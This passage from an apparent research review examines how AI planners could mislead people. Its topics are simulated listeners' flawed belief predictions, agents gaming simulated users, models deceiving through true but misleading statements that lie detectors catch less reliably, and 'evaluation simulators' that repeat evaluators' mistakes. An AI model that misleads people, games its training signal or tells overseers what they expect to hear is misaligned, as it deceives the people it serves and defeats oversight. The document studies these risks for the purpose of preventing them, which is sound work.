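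The simulated people also changed their views more often than the real ones did, but by smaller amounts. This matters for an objective that limits false belief. Suppose ten technicians start with a credence of 0.70 that a machine is sound. A misleading message raises two of them to 0.98 and leaves the other eight unchanged, so the average rises to 0.756. A simulation that moved all ten to 0.756 would get the average right but miss the two people the message deceived.

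Pohl and colleagues also asked people and models to rank the comments by how convincing they were. The models' rankings were essentially unrelated to people's, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed a lot with one another, so no model could have predicted every individual's ranking from the comments alone. But the models tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating.

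These experiments covered one round of comments. In a longer simulation, each predicted belief is the starting point for the next, and Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which the simulated listener moves further and further from the real one. A planner that predicts a whole conversation in advance faces this risk even if it starts with an accurate report of the person's beliefs.

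Predictions for groups can be much better. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-5.2 closely matched average human belief changes across 63 combinations of news headline, political affiliation and label, with a correlation of 0.861. A Gemma model had a similar correlation, 0.851, but its belief changes were too small. A Llama model had a correlation of 0.716, and its changes were too large. A designer could use the best of these models to predict an average response, but would still need to know how much people vary around it.

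### Verified changes of mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses real arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that succeeded and one that failed. Eight language models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

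Cohen's kappa measures how often two sets of judgements agree, after allowing for chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of cases in which they agree and c is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Half of the replies in this study had succeeded, so c is 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters about 59 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.178), and the worst, GPT-4o mini, about 54 per cent (0.079).

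The task was difficult because the models had no information about the poster beyond the post, and some people may have changed their minds without saying so. The study also didn't test how well other people could guess the poster's reaction, so the low agreement doesn't prove that the models are worse than a human guesser. Still, a planner that used them as observer models would often be wrong about individuals.

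A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted too many arguments, while GLM-4.7 rejected too many. If a simulated listener is too hard to convince, the planner will underestimate the harm of a false or misleading statement. If the listener is too easy to convince, the planner will overestimate how well a correction works, so it might add one sentence of explanation and wrongly predict that this clears up a real person's confusion.

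The wording of the instructions also affected the answers. When told to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight models predicted less often that the poster would be convinced. The Gemini model gave the same answer under both instructions only 41 per cent of the time. A designer who switches from one instruction to the other therefore gets a very different observer model.

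Chen and colleagues found that longer replies and replies with links persuaded both people and models more often. But people were persuaded more by replies that brought in new material, and models by replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, so the models in each pair agreed more with each other than either did with people. Two models that were each right 59 per cent of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree in about 52 per cent of cases, for a kappa of only 0.03, so the models must be making many of the same mistakes. The highest kappa was between Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.7, which come from different developers.

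### Giving the simulated listener explicit beliefs

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more realistic listener by separating its beliefs from its language. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked propositions with a probability for each one. For example, the listener's belief that social media makes people stupid might depend on its belief that short videos reduce attention span.

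A language model breaks each message into claims and identifies the beliefs that each claim bears on. Fixed equations then shift the probabilities the simulated listener assigns to those beliefs, with larger shifts for claims that are more relevant or better suited to the kinds of argument the listener prefers. Finally, a language model writes the listener's reply. The listener's beliefs therefore carry over from one message to the next and change by a known rule.

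The researchers compared this listener with a plain language model and with a language model whose instructions described the network. They also used a deliberately bad persuader that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false".

| Listener | Human-likeness score (out of 100) | Error in predicting people's beliefs | Extra belief change from repetition, compared with GPT-5's arguments | Rank of repetition among six persuaders |
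|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.1429 | −0.069 | 6th |
| Language model with network in its instructions | 64.2 | 0.1450 | +0.098 | 1st |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 0.1454 | +0.076 | 2nd |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 | – | – |

The prediction errors are a more direct test than the human-likeness scores, which look impressive but came from another language model. The network's advantage over the plain model in prediction error was less than 2 per cent. These figures came from 76 people discussing a single proposition, and Moore and colleagues call the result a "pilot signal".

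The error of 0.1507 for real people came from using one person's final beliefs to predict those of another who had started with similar beliefs. All three simulators had slightly lower errors. Any one person's response is partly idiosyncratic, so a prediction close to the average will often be more accurate than another person's response. The simulators' lower errors therefore don't show that they understand people better than people do.

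The results for repetition are more worrying. In one case, a plain language model's belief moved by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the persuader only repeated itself, but by less than 0.01 in response to GPT-5's arguments. The test rests on the assumption that repetition would work less well on people. If so, a planner trained on the plain model could learn that a bare assertion is enough to correct a false belief.

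Moore and colleagues also tracked people's beliefs after each message. The participants fell into two groups of similar size, one whose beliefs hardly changed and one whose beliefs changed a lot, often early in the conversation. This fits Pohl and colleagues' finding that people change their views less often than simulated people, but by more when they do. A single listener with average reactions would represent neither group.

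### Simulated users make the job easier

Simulated people also behave differently from real ones during a task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers dealing with an AI agent, and compared the results with those of 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with language models.

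Most simulated users were more cooperative than real ones. They gave more details up front, were more polite and complained less when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. A few models built specially to imitate users led to lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty following the instructions, not to greater realism.

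The study didn't measure beliefs, but its results probably matter for deception too. A cooperative listener who says everything on her mind gives the planner many chances to notice a misunderstanding. A planner trained only with such listeners might never learn to ask a customer what she thinks she has agreed to when she just answers "ok".

More capable models did not reliably make better simulated users. In a small test on 50 tasks, a more detailed prompt based on the study's findings made some behaviours more realistic but lowered the overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also found little advantage in larger models, with GPT-5 and another very large model barely better at imitating particular users than a model with 8 billion parameters.

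Training on human conversations may work better. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained this way, with extra training to show 13 realistic kinds of user behaviour. Agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulated users, so what they learned was not specific to one simulator. But all nine test users were language models, so the result could depend on habits that language models share.

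### Can an agent plan what others will believe?

An AI system with a poor model of human belief can still plan well using that model. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models could get characters to believe specific things through actions alone. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that an object is in one room when it is in another. It could do this by letting him see the object, sending him away and then moving it.

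The test had 600 tasks, some of which required several beliefs at once or beliefs about another character's beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model of the six to outperform human participants, though people's results varied less across settings. All six models and the participants found true beliefs easier to produce than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging for safety but note that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.

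Each task also had a version made up of questions about what the characters believed. Among the tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 failed the question version of 102 but succeeded in the action version of 74 of those. Testing a model with questions about beliefs can therefore underestimate its ability to change them.

The characters in this test were much simpler than people. They went wherever the model sent them, and the program updated their beliefs by fixed rules based on what they had seen. The planner had a reliable observer model, so the test measured how well it could use one. With a wrong observer model, the same ability would help the planner find a plan that gives the simulated observer true beliefs, regardless of what a real person would come to believe.

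### Training against simulated listeners

A designer who does not trust any single language model might use several as an observer set and require a plan to be honest for all of them. In the earlier example, three observer models cut a misleading plan's chance of passing from 16 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but only because their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the plan passes all three about 3.4 per cent of the time, and the designer would need more than ten models to get back to 0.4 per cent. The 0.5 figure is only illustrative. Chen and colleagues' results show that models share errors about persuasion, but nobody has measured how strongly their errors about deceptive plans are correlated.

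Training makes these errors more dangerous, because a planner that searches for high-scoring plans will tend to find the ones its observer model gets wrong. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this problem in agents trained to complete tasks with a simulated user. When the user's replies were highly predictable, the agents learned to exploit its habits, for example by phrasing questions to draw favourable answers. Their training reward kept improving while their real ability to do the tasks got worse. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that agents can also exploit a simulated user's tendency to agree with their mistakes.

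In *LOGIGEN*, making the simulated user's replies more random made the agents more robust. But random variation in one model's replies is unlikely to correct a mistake about what people believe if every reply contains it. If a model consistently predicts that people understand a technical warning, sampling it many times will mostly produce the same prediction in different words.

None of these studies trained a planner against simulated beliefs and then measured what people believed after dealing with it. The claim that such training could produce a planner that satisfies the simulator but misleads people is therefore an inference. The exploited simulators in *LOGIGEN* support it, as do the results of Moore and colleagues, who found that the ranking of persuaders depended on which simulated listener they faced. They call this dependence a warning against using simulators as training objectives.

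A more varied observer set might help. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large language models update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that they can also follow other rules when instructed to. Designers could have one listener overreact to evidence and another favour conclusions she likes. These listeners would differ in how they weigh a message, but they might still share a misreading of what it says. Designers would also need evidence that real people follow rules like these. (Lang and Forré's proposed covering models would use a language model's internal signals instead of its stated predictions, so none of these experiments tests that idea directly.)

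For now, simulated listeners are most useful for screening out bad plans before testing the rest on people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard cases. They add that agreement among several simulators cannot replace this human test. The test need not be very large to find common problems. If a planner's conversations mislead 5 per cent of people, questioning 60 people chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, provided the questions cover the false belief and people answer honestly.

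## Can a planner avoid deception without modelling beliefs at all?

A short proof shows that no rule can guarantee anything about people's beliefs without assuming something about the people. This applies even to some proposals for honest AI that would let designers stop worrying about errors in the observer model if they worked. These proposals refer only to what a planner says, knows or gains, and never mention the observer's beliefs.

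### Known and unknown observers

Suppose that the planner faces a single observer who follows Bayes' rule, and that it knows her prior and her likelihoods. Let w₀ be the true state and m a signal, where silence also counts as a signal. After seeing m, her credence in the truth is

P(w₀ | m) = P(w₀) · P(m | w₀) / P(m)

Here P(m) is the probability she gave to seeing m, averaged over the states she considers possible. Her credence in the truth falls only if P(m | w₀) is less than P(m). This can't happen for every signal, because the signals' probabilities add up to one both in the true state and on average. At least one signal therefore does not lower her credence in the truth. In the amber-lamp case, that signal is a dark lamp for observer A and a lit one for observer B.

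The proof assumes that she initially gives the truth some probability, and that the planner knows the truth and can send any signal she thinks possible. A robot that has run out of tags, for example, may lack the one signal that would help. The result is also modest, because her credence in a falsehood may have been over the limit from the start, and with three or more states, one false belief can grow while another shrinks.

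If the observer could be anyone, any signal the robot sends about a faulty machine could mislead her, as long as the robot has at least two possible signals. A technician might start at even odds and expect that signal from 99 per cent of sound machines and 1 per cent of faulty ones. After seeing it, she would be 99 per cent sure that the machine is sound. Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what she expects, so the signal could be a tag, a lamp, a written report, silence or even a long explanation, since the whole explanation counts as one signal.

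The problem remains even if the observer's prior is fixed. If she starts out 70 per cent sure that the machine is sound, a signal takes her over the limit of 0.9 whenever she thinks it is more than about 3.9 times as likely if the machine is sound as if it isn't. Choosing signals at random doesn't help either. If the robot picks evenly among 100 signals, there is a possible observer whom 99 of them would mislead.

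So there is a safe signal for every known observer, but no single signal is safe for all observers. Many of the observers in the second half of the proof are absurd, and designers can reasonably rule out someone who takes "this machine is faulty" as evidence that it is sound. Ruling her out still requires an assumption about observers, but that assumption can be much weaker than a full observer model, so proposals that do without such a model are still worth examining.

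### Saying only what is true

The simplest rule is that the planner may state only what it believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) calls this honesty, but prefers a standard of truthfulness, which requires the statements themselves to be true, because outsiders can check a statement against the facts without working out what an AI system believes. In its narrow form, the truthfulness standard ignores how listeners react.

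The advantage is that the guarantee holds whoever is listening, because a true statement stays true even if the planner is completely wrong about what people believe. But the guarantee covers only statements, and people also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. The factory robot never tags a fault-free machine, so it never signals anything false, but it misleads the technician by leaving a faulty machine untagged.

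True statements can mislead too. Suppose the motor is faulty and the robot reports, correctly, that the bearings passed inspection. If the technician expects to hear this report for 60 per cent of sound motors and 10 per cent of faulty ones, her credence that the motor is sound rises from 0.70 to 0.93.

Philosophers of language call a suggestion of this kind an implicature. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives an example from an American court case. A lawyer asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also had personal Swiss accounts, and his answer suggested that he hadn't.

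Berger tested whether three small language models could deceive without lying. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a lie, and a misleading answer that was not false. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B did no better than chance. Berger also trained detectors to recognise when a model's internal activity represents a statement as false. These generally caught lies more reliably than misleading answers, although training them on dialogue helped.

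The models were told to deceive, so the experiment shows that they can mislead without lying, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so unprompted. Berger also wrote the misleading answers by hand, so calling them misleading was a judgement about how readers would take them, which is the judgement a truthfulness rule is meant to avoid.

Models can also write such statements themselves. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues had a language model play a corporate lobbyist who proposes amendments to real bills. The amendments had to benefit a particular company without revealing which one.

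Researchers rarely test for misleading truths. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, examined 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All 50 tested for false content, nine tested for omissions, and only three touched on statements that are true but misleading. Shi and colleagues explain that judging such statements requires a sophisticated sense of what people would infer from them. They also warn that a system with a reason to deceive may prefer misleading truths because these are the hardest to detect and penalise.

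Deciding whether a statement is true can also require a model of the observer. "This machine is safe to run" might mean safe today or safe until the next service. Evans and colleagues would judge an ambiguous claim by how listeners are likely to read it, so even a standard that ignores listeners' reactions depends on predicting how they understand words.

Evans and colleagues recognise that a truthful system could still mislead people by choosing which facts to state, and suggest that people ask follow-up questions. If the technician asks whether the remark about the bearings was misleading, a truthful robot can't falsely say no. But to answer correctly, it has to infer what she concluded from the remark.

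Language models may be better at judging whether they have misled someone than at avoiding misleading them. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared how well models produce appropriate answers with how well they judge them. One task used questions that rest on a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" Models often left the assumption uncorrected when answering, but most were much better at judging whether a given answer had accepted it. However, the judging instructions stated the false assumption, while a robot asked whether it has misled someone would have to work out what that person wrongly believes.

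### Disclosing everything

A planner could try to avoid misleading omissions by telling people everything it knows. The factory robot would publish a log of every sensor reading, test result and action. It would hide nothing, and it wouldn't need to predict what the technician already believes. Dworczak and Pavan's work on persuasion offers some support, since it implies that full disclosure is best for a sender who wants the receiver to have accurate beliefs, provided the receiver understands every signal.

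People also have to notice what the planner discloses. Suppose the log has 200 lines, one of which records the fault, and the technician reads 20 of them at random. She has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the line that matters. If she misses it, her conclusion depends on how thorough she thinks she was:

| Chance she thinks she had of noticing a fault | Credence in "sound" if she sees none |
|---|---|
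| 10% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.98 |

These calculations are the same as for a missing tag, except that the technician's confidence in her own reading replaces her confidence in the robot. Full disclosure therefore misleads a technician who overestimates how carefully she reads. Evans and colleagues similarly worry that users may ignore caveats, as they ignore terms of service.

The robot could highlight the line about the fault. But then it has to decide which lines matter to her, and she will draw the same kind of conclusion from a missing highlight as from a missing tag.

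Even an observer who sees all of the planner's data may not understand it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes a drone that streams all its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. The laser measurements are just a cloud of points to her, so the drone may have a much better idea of what is in front of it. The drone could translate its data into plain language, but it would have to choose what to include and how to phrase it, which brings back the problems of truthful statements.

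Full disclosure therefore works even when the planner is wrong about what people already know, but not when it is wrong about how much they will read or understand. It works best for short records and expert readers. For example, an engineer who can search the log for the word "fault" doesn't need the robot to predict what she is looking for.

### Letting people ask what the system knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses the model to search for actions whose results will look good on camera. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look fine whatever was happening. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to report that information when people ask.

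If this worked, the technician could ask the robot whether a machine was faulty. The robot wouldn't have to predict her beliefs, because she would decide for herself what she needed to know.

Friedl and colleagues give the problem a precise form. "Latent" facts are ones the questioner can't observe directly, such as a crack inside a sealed motor. Let o be what the system has observed. An answer y is honest if

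P(y | o) ≥ P(y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

where P stands for the system's own beliefs. In other words, an honest answer is the system's best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information gives honest answers that are also always true. This suggests training a system to be honest by rewarding true answers.

Human evaluators can reward only the answers they judge to be true, so a system can earn the same reward by giving whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an "evaluation simulator". It gives the same answers as an honest system whenever the evaluator is right, so perfect feedback can't distinguish the two.

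Suppose designers train the robot on 1,000 machines with visible faults, all of which the technician judges correctly. An honest robot and an evaluation simulator both get 1,000 answers right. Later, a machine develops a crack inside its casing, which the robot detects but the technician would miss. The honest robot answers "faulty" and the simulator answers "sound".

The impossibility theorem covers any training method that selects systems only by whether they perform optimally under all the training conditions. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other situation, the method may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, the result is worse, because every optimal system is then an evaluation simulator.

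To simulate an evaluation, a system must be able to predict what the evaluator will believe. Training meant to make an observer model unnecessary can therefore create one inside the system, and the system then repeats people's mistakes back to them.

The theorem proves that perfect feedback on behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely. A training method could still produce honest systems if it favoured them for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings, to provide some of the feedback.

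Whether an honest robot avoids deception would still depend on how the person understands the question. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system think in terms of the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They point out that without this assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer. In the factory, "faulty" might mean "unsafe to run" to the technician and "outside the manufacturer's specification" to the robot. An answer that is honest in the robot's sense could then give her a false belief about safety.

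The definition also ignores how confident the system is. A robot that thinks a machine is 51 per cent likely to be sound gives the honest answer "sound", and a technician who expects the robot to be nearly certain will be far too confident. The robot could report the probability instead, if she knows how to interpret it. She also has to think to ask, and someone who is confident in a false belief has little reason to.

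### Removing the reward for false beliefs

Designers can also try to make false beliefs useless to the planner. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, where the right state is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

Let Z(a) stand for what the observer would believe after the planner takes action a, and let U be the planner's total reward. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest expected value of

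U(a, Z(a))

A path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a fixed default action. When the planner compares its options, it calculates the reward as if the observer's beliefs had developed as they would under the default. Changing her beliefs no longer earns it anything, so it has no incentive to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay put, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path, for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

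The same logic applies to beliefs. A robot trained this way wouldn't mislead the technician to benefit from her mistake, but if she formed a false belief by accident, the robot could exploit it and would have no reason to correct it.

The new objective doesn't change the robot's behaviour in the factory. The robot leaves faults untagged because a tag stops the line, and it would do this whatever the technician believed. Her false belief is a side effect, which path-specific objectives don't penalise. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

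One simulation modelled a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but the preferences still changed because good recommendations kept showing users the same topics. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat. Beliefs about a robot are probably unstable in the same way, since people draw conclusions from everything it does.

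Sahbane and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on deception in the two toy games where they tried their shield. In the war game, a weak army can deter an attack by pretending to be strong. They trained the army with an objective that ignored how its move affected the enemy's decision, and it learned to retreat when weak and defend when strong. It learned this honest policy because the game happens to reward a weak army for retreating and a strong one for defending. If the game had instead rewarded a weak army for defending, the army would have defended and looked strong even without an incentive to deceive.

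In the other game, one player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a number to a second player, who bets on what the first player saw. The first player usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. All its reward depends on the second player's bet, so when training ignored its influence on that bet, every policy was equally good and it learned nothing. With the shield, it learned the best honest policy. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that path-specific objectives also stop an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating with people. A robot whose main job is to inform a technician can't do that job if it gets no reward from her understanding.

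Path-specific objectives tolerate inaccurate forecasts of people's beliefs well. The planner needs to forecast what people would believe under the default action, and this forecast is an observer model. Even if the forecast is wrong, the objective still removes the incentive to deceive, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on what the planner does. The simplest version assumes that beliefs stay as they are now. This still requires some measurement of current beliefs, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge can be hard.

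### Testing belief by behaviour

Ward and colleagues define belief by how a person acts, without referring to anything in her mind. By their definition, a person believes a claim if she acts as though she knew it was true and would have acted differently if she had known it was false. For example, a technician who leaves a machine closed, but would have opened it if she had known it was faulty, believes that it is sound.

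This test needs no prior, likelihood or theory of reasoning. It also prevents a common mistake in inferring beliefs from actions. If someone would leave even a known fault alone because her shift is ending, she doesn't meet the second condition, so her inaction doesn't count as a belief that the machine is sound. But she may still believe that it is sound and tell the next shift so, and the test would miss that belief.

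The test also treats belief as all or nothing, so it can't enforce a limit of 0.9. Ward and colleagues accept that a continuous measure could be more precise, but argue that when agents have reasons to influence one another's behaviour, the relevant kind of belief is the kind a person acts on.

The main difficulty is working out what the observer would have done if she had known the truth. Sahbane and colleagues could calculate this because they gave their algorithm the other player's policy. A planner dealing with people has to predict what they would have done, which requires a model of their goals and choices instead of their beliefs.

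Designers could run an experiment to estimate how many technicians the robot's silence leaves with a false belief. Suppose they tell a random half of the technicians that a machine is faulty, and 90 per cent of them open it. The other half see only an untagged machine, and 8 per cent open it. If everyone who opens the machine without being told would also open it if told, then 82 per cent of technicians leave it closed but would open it if they knew about the fault. By the behavioural test, the robot's silence has left them with a false belief.

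The experiment doesn't require anyone to report a belief and doesn't use the robot's observer model. But it gives a figure for a group, not for individual technicians, and it applies only to people who resemble the participants. The technicians in the informed half also have to understand and believe what the designers tell them.

### How the proposals compare

| Approach | What it can guarantee | Errors about the observer that it tolerates | What it still assumes about her |
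|---|---|---|---|
| Saying only what is true | No false statements | Errors about her existing beliefs | She understands the words as intended and draws no false conclusions from them or from silence |
| Disclosing everything | No hidden information | Errors about what she already knows | She notices and understands the parts that matter |
| Answering questions honestly | The system's best guess about whatever she asks | Errors about what she believes or wants to know | She asks the right questions and uses the system's concepts |
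| Removing the reward for false beliefs | No incentive to mislead her | Inaccurate forecasts that don't depend on the planner's actions | She rarely forms harmful false beliefs by accident |
| Testing belief by behaviour | No false belief that changes her present action | Errors about how she reasons | The designers know how she would act if she knew the truth |

Each guarantee applies only when designers can put the approach into practice. For honest answers, nobody yet has a training method that ensures it.

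Some of these approaches make up for one another's weaknesses. Bronston had a reason to choose a misleading truth because he gained from what the lawyer would conclude. A system that gains nothing from people's false beliefs has no such reason, so removing the incentive would make it less likely to exploit a truthfulness rule. The rule also prevents false statements that a system might make for other reasons, such as to save time.

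Even together, these measures would fail the technician from a plant where red tags mark machines that have passed inspection. Suppose the robot puts a red tag on a faulty machine. It has said nothing false by its own conventions, has published its full log, would answer any question honestly, and gains nothing from her mistake. But she thinks she knows what the tag means, so she doesn't read the log or ask, and she leaves the machine closed. The behavioural test would identify her false belief, but only if the designers knew that she would have opened the machine had she known about the fault.
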